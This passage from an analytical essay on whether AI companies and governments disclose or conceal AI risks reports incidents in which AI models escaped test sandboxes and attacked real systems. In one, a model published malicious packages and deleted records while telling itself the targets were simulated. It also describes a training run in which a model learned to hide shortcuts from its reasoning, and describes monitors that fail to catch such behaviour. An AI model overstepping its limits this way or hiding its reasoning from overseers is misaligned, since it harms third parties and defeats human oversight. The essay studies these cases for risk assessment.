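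Bengio and Kayser-Bril could both be partly right. A company could talk freely about extinction, which does it little harm and makes its products sound powerful, while playing down specific faults in the models it sells. A company's disclosures about those faults are therefore better evidence of its honesty than its warnings about the future.

### Four break-ins and a corrected explanation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. In each test the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computers. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but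 a configuration error gave it access.

In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them had leaked to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

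Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation, and the company accepted this. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task, and that it had been reckless.

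The September assessment discloses much that a company protecting its reputation would leave out. The audit before release had not revealed that the model could behave this badly. A newer monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. Two newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated version of the incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic published the full transcript of the worst incident and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

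The first explanation was probably an honest mistake. Anthropic said it had been in a hurry to disclose, and its own researchers found the error within six weeks. It also had other reasons to be open. OpenAI had disclosed first, and the organisations the models attacked might have discovered the source themselves. Anthropic also cites the incidents as a reason to slow the development of the most advanced AI, a policy it already favoured, so a critic like Kayser-Bril could say the disclosure served its interests. But a company that only wanted to advertise its models' power would hardly have dwelt on the failure of its own tests.

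A fourth break-in happened in January 2026, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about seven months. The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could not have concealed an incident it didn't know about. As at Chernobyl, the people in charge can disclose only what they know, and at an AI company some of that information comes from the models' reasoning.

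### A faulty training run and a weakening monitor

Companies read the reasoning that AI models write out before they act, and can have another model check it for signs of trouble. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts in its tasks accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

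African governments did something similar with meningitis when Saudi Arabia put countries that reported it at a disadvantage. Penalising reports of a problem is more likely to reduce the reports than the problem. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It could have fixed the mistake without disclosing it, and few people outside the company would have known.

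Google had been less forthcoming the year before. In April 2025, it published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an expert on AI governance called the report "meager", according to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke promises Google had made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. The blogger thezvi welcomed the length in *Gemini 4 Argon* but found "some issues with spin". Google compared the new model with one older model on some measures and with a different one on others, choosing so that the new model always came out ahead. This would give readers of the summary too good an impression without anyone having to lie.

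The British government's record is unusually open. In December 2025 it published two years of results from its tests of leading models (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). On 2 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report on how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving AI system. It found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what the reasoning reveals. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

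The AI Security Institute also disclosed its own mistake. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents that it had deliberately given internet access went far beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest tests. By October, it had tightened its controls and was resuming most of those tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute was far more open about this mistake than the Atomic Energy Commission was about its nuclear tests.

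These cases show that companies and governments sometimes volunteer embarrassing information about AI. We cannot tell from them what fraction of it becomes public, because nobody can count undiscovered secrets, a problem Grimes also faced.

### What companies and governments have held back

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating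 with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have good reasons for talking to an outside evaluator and still share something that breaks a reasonable rule. Only someone who had read the messages could say whether this happened. Nothing public so far shows that OpenAI was hiding a particular danger, but the dismissals may make concealment easier. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Other OpenAI employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less. Anthropic's agreement with METR avoids this problem, at least for one investigation, by giving staff explicit permission.

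The American government has been less open about its tests than the British one. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Google said it was taking part in the government's process while it gradually released its new model, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In November, The Information reported that the administration would not release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

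The public knows that this framework exists, unlike the kind of secret programme Kokotajlo fears. Officials may have good reasons to withhold details, since describing a test can help a developer to pass it or an attacker to learn what a model can do. But the refusal leaves the public unable to tell whether officials have found anything alarming. In the unravelling argument, people learn to distrust a ministry that publishes only good news. If a ministry publishes nothing, its silence does not help them tell a harmless model from a dangerous one.

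Secrecy about cryptography has a much better justification. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* after their models found weaknesses in the methods that protect data. The companies had told the American government about the weaknesses and said that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to some of their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Publishing the details before anyone had repaired the weaknesses could create the danger that a warning is supposed to prevent.

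The companies at least told the public that they were withholding something, which officials usually avoid when they want to hide a danger. Independent scrutiny is weaker. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, though the companies' statement announced no pause. The agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, the reason for secrecy weakens over time, and people who rely on the affected methods will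 need to know which ones to replace.

### What three governments told their people

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He was accusing those who warn about AI of deceiving the public, a charge Kayser-Bril makes less bluntly. Three weeks later Trump announced a task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

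Calling the September remark deception would require evidence that Trump privately thought the danger was real, such as a briefing to that effect and some sign that he accepted it. No such evidence is public. The administration was already seeking early access to the strongest models by then, but it could have been worried about hackers and foreign armies while dismissing extinction as fantasy. The later statements could reflect a partial change of mind, or an adjustment to public opinion around the November elections with no change in belief. Trump's opposition to strong regulation barely changed, and disagreement about policy explains most of the record without any deception.

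China's warnings about AI grew stronger in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems design better ones, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

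An essay in a party journal is a poor guide to what the party's leaders believe. The party could have published it out of real alarm, to prepare officials for tighter control over Chinese companies, or to encourage other countries to accept limits on AI. China's economic planning agency had said earlier that month that the country would speed up AI legislation, so the government may act as if it believes the warning. The essay is evidence against a simple rule that dictatorships hide dangers. Beijing concealed SARS when an outbreak reflected badly on its own officials and threatened its trade, but it can warn about AI in general without blaming anyone in China.

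In Britain, the public can compare what Prime Minister Andy Burnham said with what his experts told him. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter dated 29 November, and his office published it the next day. The institute wrote that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read this passage, including the uncertainty, to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He added that he did not want to be alarmist.

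His own language was stronger in places. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes him saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Burnham also had a motive for threat inflation, because public concern could help him get the G20 countries to adopt an agreement on AI when Britain hosts their summit in 2027. But there is little sign of it. The letter roughly shows what officials believe (*p* in the earlier notation), the speech shows what they want the public to believe (*q*), and the two are close. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Washington or Beijing.

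One of the principles Burnham proposes for the G20 agreement is that developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Companies could have withheld much of what they disclosed in 2026.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on disclosing AI risks. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority within 24 hours if it imminently threatens someone's life. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

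The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen models and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The four break-ins at Anthropic probably fall outside this definition, because they injured nobody, as far as anyone has reported, and the company found no attempt to hide them. If so, the law would have let Anthropic say nothing about the most serious misbehaviour it had seen in its models.

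SB 53 only partly addresses the secrecy that Kokotajlo fears. Developers don't have to publish a report on a model until they make it available to others. They do have to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but those summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state therefore learns of dangers the company has assessed, but the public may not.

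The law also protects employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection does not cover a researcher who takes concerns to a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR. SB 53 would probably not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, even if the three researchers were entirely right about what happened.

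The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026, when EU whistleblower law also began to cover breaches of the Act. These reports also go to officials first, and officials who receive a warning may have the same reasons to keep quiet as those who handled blood products or outbreaks.

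### Barnett's forecast so far

Barnett forecast a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deceptive AI, and eight years remain before the forecast's deadline. The federal government has no such requirement. Barnett cited Biden's executive order on AI safety as part of his evidence that society was paying attention, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

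Attention has grown since then much as Barnett expected. Burnham told the committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law, and the President opposes strong regulation, but three such bills would have seemed far-fetched in early 2025. A 60% chance of some federal safety rules by 2035 still looks reasonable but may be too low.

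Sensible requirements for detecting deception are harder to predict, because lawmakers can only require methods that exist. For now, inspectors would rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning. Google's accident shows how easily training can make that reasoning less informative, and Taylor and colleagues found that several of the conditions for monitoring are getting worse. Congress could pass the rule Barnett predicted, and regulators and the companies themselves could still be wrong about what the models are doing.

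## Whether AI will make it easier or harder to mislead a population

In the cases described so far, people collected the evidence, wrote the reports and decided what to pass on, and any of them could distort a warning or leak it. AI is beginning to do some of this work. Carl Shulman argued in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that AI could leave societies far better informed about dangers, but he also described how it could leave some much worse informed.

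### Shulman's case for honest advice

Shulman imagines AI advisers that forecast well enough for leaders to trust them on difficult questions. His main example is COVID-19, which he says caused more than $10 trillion in damage.

Shulman thinks that even if officials in Wuhan held back bad news, an AI adviser in Beijing could have worked out what was happening from newspapers and conflicting reports, and warned the leadership how much an uncontrolled epidemic would damage the party. Local officials would have had AI advisers too, and an official who reported the outbreak on a trusted AI's recommendation could have cited that advice if his superiors tried to blame him.

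In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped other laboratories from testing for the virus while its own faulty test caused delays. Shulman thinks a trusted adviser would have shown the White House how this could lose the president votes, giving him a reason to overrule the agency. Politicians were also slow to buy vaccines in bulk before the trials finished, because they would look foolish if the vaccines failed. If everyone knew that an honest AI recommended buying them, refusing would be the bigger political risk.

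Voters could use the same advice to work out whom to blame, for example by asking how much of the damage from a hurricane was due to the government's poor response. Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters switched parties because of the answers, the political effect could be enormous.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is also about power, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such sabotage would help the party only if voters blamed the wrong people, and that many would be horrified by it. This is a fair answer, but it depends on voters, as well as leaders, having good advisers.

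Accurate advice should help most with dangers that leaders share. In the earlier inequality, an official who wrongly thinks her silence has no effect on the risk of extinction has no selfish reason to speak, and a better forecast could give her one. But in the example of the failing dam, even if she were certain that her silence would cause the disaster, her expected cost would rise only to two years' salary, which is no more than she gains by staying silent. An adviser that served only her interests might tell her which secrets were safe to keep. For local dangers like this one, politically protecting officials who report bad news would probably help more than better forecasts.

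### How anyone could know that an AI is honest

Shulman acknowledges that people would have good reason to be suspicious if they asked ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI and it recommended rules that favour the company. He thinks society needs to do a lot of work to test claims that AIs are honest, and that trustworthy advice has to spread faster than AI propaganda.

He expects leaders to use systems that their political allies have built or audited, and thinks AI could be easier to inspect than a human adviser. He also expects honest systems from rival camps to agree on the facts. An honest AI made by American conservatives, for instance, would tell them that hostility to vaccines was killing their own voters.

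Agreement between rivals' AI systems would be useful evidence, though less so if the systems had learned from the same misleading text. A leader could also check an AI adviser's past forecasts, but an adviser could be right about thousands of ordinary questions and still mislead people about the one danger its makers wanted to hide. Inspecting how the adviser reached its answer would help, but the British government's testers have found that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models are doing.

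### Regimes that come to believe their own propaganda

Shulman doubts that many people would choose an AI that openly lied to them. Even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people enjoy news that flatters their side, and some might ask an AI to help them keep their religious or political beliefs. AI could also write polished arguments in bulk for views that few experts will defend.

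Shulman worries about governments that already manage opinion as a matter of policy, such as those of China and North Korea. Such a government might score citizens' loyalty and use AI to maximize the scores. People who sincerely believed the party line would score best, and some of them would become the next leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and this kind of scoring might have stopped him. Shulman also suggests that Iran's ruling clerics might notice that some AI systems weakened people's faith while others strengthened it. If they chose the second kind for everyone, including themselves, they could become steadily more extreme.

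Sharing the population's fate or risking exposure would not make such leaders honest about a danger they did not believe in. They would be like the Soviet officials who came to believe their own claims that their reactors were safe.

Shulman's best guess is still that AI will come out "hugely in favour of improved epistemology", meaning that people will understand the world much better and mostly agree on the facts. He gives no calculation for this. His optimism is most convincing where people can compare AI advisers and drop one that misleads them, and much less so where a government chooses the adviser. Shulman admits there may be little anyone can do about a regime committed to its own delusions. AI companies could refuse to supply such a regime, but it could download a free model instead.

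### What chatbots already say about governments

Governments already influence what chatbots say, including chatbots made in other countries. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how this happens in China in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). Chatbots learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. In the Chinese part of one public collection, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. That was about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

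The researchers then further trained a freely available model on news articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democracy.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China. Without knowing which was which, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Waight and colleagues also tested models on 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English.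 Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5.

Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't prove that state media caused these differences. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far but gives governments a new reason to control the press. State media are often free to read while independent newspapers charge, which makes state articles easier to collect. Languages with little text online are especially exposed to this influence. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China.

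Governments can also influence what a model refuses to discuss. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave more inaccurate answers, though the gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused questions about political figures when users asked in Russian. Some of the refusals in that study may not have been censorship, because it could count a model's saying it did not know a politician as a refusal.

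Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test by changing only the country in a request. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they even refused some requests for help organising peacefully in support of the government.

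These studies are mostly about politics, and a model that praises a country's leaders might still give honest advice about its drinking water. But Liu and colleagues point out that refusals are hard to observe. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, while only the person who asked sees a refusal. The unravelling argument requires people to notice a silence before they can become suspicious of it. The Chinese models also refused some criticism that would not help anyone organise. China's censors have often tolerated such criticism, which helps the leadership learn where local officials are failing. If chatbots block more of it, the leaders may also be less well informed.

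### How persuasive AI is

A government that wants to deceive people has to be believed, and AI is very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

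AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a canvasser.

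The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This makes a hopeful finding from *Just the Facts* (2026) less reassuring. In that study, an AI gave people who believed conspiracy theories relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade them. Their belief fell by about 12 points, roughly as much as with an AI that was trying to persuade them. But a government could probably use invented facts to create false beliefs.

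When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert propaganda. They divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21.

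Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. The secret arguments had little effect, perhaps because the subject seldom came up, so the experiment does not show that secret arguments fail to persuade people who are interested in a topic.

### What this means for deception by governments

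Real campaigns have struggled even to reach people. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments. Sponsors spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the American elections of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Most of the advertisements were Republican, but the Democrats won in a landslide. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mainly from their own circles. Experts warned that some foreign activity may not have come to light.

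These campaigns had to compete for the attention of people who didn't want to hear from them. A government that plays down a danger to its own citizens is in a much stronger position. People frightened of a new disease will ask about it themselves, so a government that controls the chatbot they use doesn't need to find an audience. They may also have no settled view that the chatbot would need to change. The effects of persuasion fade, but that matters less here because a few weeks of false reassurance can do harm, as the comparison of the two Fox News programmes suggested.

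However, neither persuasion experiment tested this situation. Participants discussed policies and donations, not whether they were in danger, and they had no direct evidence, such as bodies or empty shelves, that contradicted the chatbot. People may also be harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. A government that wants to deceive people is unlikely to disclose its chatbot's purpose, but a journalist might reveal it.

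### Fewer people to leak a secret

A government that can keep a danger secret may not need to persuade anyone, and automation could make secrecy easier. Grimes's formula, at the highest leak rate, gives a secret known to 500 people a 44% chance of coming out within five years. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would be about 2%.

The real drop could be larger, because the people who remained would probably be senior officials with the most to lose. Shulman argues similarly that democracies have relied on soldiers and officials who would refuse to take part in a coup, and that AI could replace them. A cover-up also needs many people's cooperation, and AI could replace the junior doctor or clerk who might have objected. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that advanced AI could also give states unprecedented powers of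 surveillance, which would make it easier to catch leakers.

Shulman proposes preventing coups by building AI systems that refuse to help with them, and by letting rival parties audit those systems and approve their rules. The same approach could work for cover-ups, though the rule would be harder to write because the AI would have to distinguish a cover-up from lawful secrecy.

AI also leaves records that people do not. After the break-ins, Anthropic could search transcripts of its models' work. An inquiry into a human cover-up often depends on what retired officials remember. But transcripts expose a deception only if an outsider can obtain them before the people responsible delete them.

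### Finding secrets in public data

Outsiders can sometimes piece together evidence of a danger from published sources, as Zhores Medvedev did with the Kyshtym accident. AI could do this constantly and cheaply by comparing official statements with death notices, satellite images, hospital purchases and local news.

An AI that checked official assurances of safety would raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 assurances, ten of which hide a serious danger. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 109 warnings, of which only nine are correct. The warnings would still be useful to a newspaper, which could investigate 109 cases but never 10,000.

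Governments could respond by publishing less, as Turkey did when it stopped releasing its total death figures, or by flooding the web with misleading text. This method also works only for dangers that leave public traces, and an AI company's internal tests may leave none.

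## How far these arguments should move an estimate of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity vary widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Elon Musk has said about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Some estimates refer to extinction and others to a collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. A single figure also doesn't show what its author assumes about honesty, so it helps to break the estimate into steps.

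### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to rate the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Depends on warnings? |
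|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% | No |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | No |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Slightly |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Yes |
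| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | Yes |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No |
| Overall estimate | About 5% | 1% | |

Premise 4 assumes that warnings fail. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave first, for example by lying or breaking out of a test environment, and calls such incidents "warning shots". He gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because people may respond to warning shots in time. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are close to what he described. Premise 5 depends on whether people can still contain the problem after a disaster.

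The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, but their overall estimate was lower, mainly because they were far more optimistic about premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith's figures give a 26% chance that both are true, given the first three, while the superforecasters' figures give about 1%. At the other extreme, Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the overall risk above 77%, partly because he did not expect civilisation to respond adequately to warning shots. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how people would respond to a danger, though none of these figures separates hiding it from mishandling it.

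Honesty about risks affects only some of the premises behind the total. A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's figures but thinks companies would hide the early incidents might raise premise 4 from 65% to 80%, which would raise the total from 5.1% to 6.3%. Even if premises 4 and 5 were both certain, the total would be only 20%, because the other premises might be false.

Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. The note announcing this gives only the new total, so it doesn't show whether he had lost confidence in warnings. In a later essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That is broader than the original question, which covered only power-seeking AI before 2070.

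He also warns that multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. When they estimate later steps, they may also fail to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the early warnings have failed, perhaps because someone hid them, and the same institutions may well fail again.

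*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises describe avoiding a catastrophe, whereas people need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The difference matters for honesty because warnings may have to get through many times. If there were a 2% chance each year that someone hid or ignored a crucial warning, the chance of at least one failure in 30 years would be about 45%.

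### A worked estimate

A simpler model shows more directly how much concealment matters. All its numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that insiders at an AI company see a danger in advance. If they disclose it, the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If they conceal it, the chance is 20%, the same as when nobody sees the danger at all. If *c* is the chance that insiders who see the danger conceal it, the total chance of catastrophe is

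0.5 × [(1 − *c*) × 0.05 + *c* × 0.20] + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125 + 0.075*c*

A forecaster who trusts the insiders and sets *c* at 10% gets a risk of 13.25%, while one who sets it at 50% gets 16.25%. A fivefold difference in how often they think insiders hide dangers changes the estimate by only three percentage points.

The difference is small because honesty can't help when nobody has seen the danger, and those cases contribute ten percentage points to both totals. Better testing would make those cases rarer. If insiders saw the danger 80% of the time, the trusting forecaster's total would fall by about four points, to 9.2%. The cynical forecaster's would fall by only about two, to 14%, because that forecaster expects insiders to hide half of what the better tests found.

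Concealment matters much more if the chance of catastrophe after concealment is 50% instead of 20%. The total becomes 0.125 + 0.225*c*, so increasing *c* from 10% to 50% raises the total by nine percentage points, from 14.75% to 23.75%.

There are good reasons to make this change. The 20% is an average over safe and unsafe systems, because a system in which nobody has seen a danger may be safe. A system is more likely to be unsafe if insiders have found a serious fault in it. Their reassurances may also lead other people to give it more power than they would give a system nobody had vouched for.

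Someone who believes that silence carries a 50% risk of death has a strong reason to speak. Insiders are therefore likely to conceal a high risk of catastrophe only if they underestimate it or if something else matters more to them.

### Limits of the historical base rate

Ideally, a forecaster would estimate *c* by counting how often in history people who knew of a serious danger hid it, but nobody has made such a count. Chernov and Sornette, for example, chose their disasters because communication had failed in them, so their cases can't show how often people hide a danger.

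Even a better sample of disasters would not reliably show how often officials hide serious dangers. Suppose officials have learned of 200 such dangers and hidden 60 of them, or 30%. Twelve of the hidden dangers and seven of the others end in disaster. If investigators expose the concealment in nine of the twelve, a historian who studies all 19 disasters will find concealment in 47% of them. If they expose it in only two, she will find it in 11%. Her records omit the most successful deceptions, which makes concealment look too rare. They also omit dangers that did no harm, including 48 hidden ones, because few people investigate them. This can make concealment look too common, since hidden dangers in this example are more likely to end in disaster. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

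The study of meningitis reports avoided part of this problem by including countries whether or not they had an epidemic. It could show that reporting changed when incentives changed, but not what share of known outbreaks governments hid.

None of the recorded cases threatened everyone. If a deception had ever led to human extinction, nobody would be here to count it, so the absence of such cases is no evidence that they are unlikely. The nearest parallel may be the physicists who checked that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere. They were careful because they would have died too, but they still worked in secret and the public had no say.

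A forecaster can still learn from the record which conditions make people hide dangers. But the record doesn't justify a precise value of *c* for AI, and a range as wide as 10% to 50% would be reasonable.

### Whether shared fate holds for AI

The danger from an AI that escaped human control would cross national borders. Bengio argues that the United States and China are therefore "in the same boat", and he hopes this will lead them to invest in safety and perhaps collaborate on it. But the danger can influence leaders only if they believe it is real.

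In September 2026 reporters asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Mason, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He said he was concerned about not winning the race with China, which he thought was about a year behind. In another answer he said, "We'll always have something to stop them" (Los Angeles Times, *It's going to be fine*, 2026). A few days later he said that winning would itself help address the risks (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

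If Trump meant all this, he doubted the danger, expected to control it and feared a rival more. In that case he was not deceiving anyone, but his own exposure to the danger gave him no reason to warn the public. Some of his advisers were worried. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those most concerned about AI improving itself unchecked.

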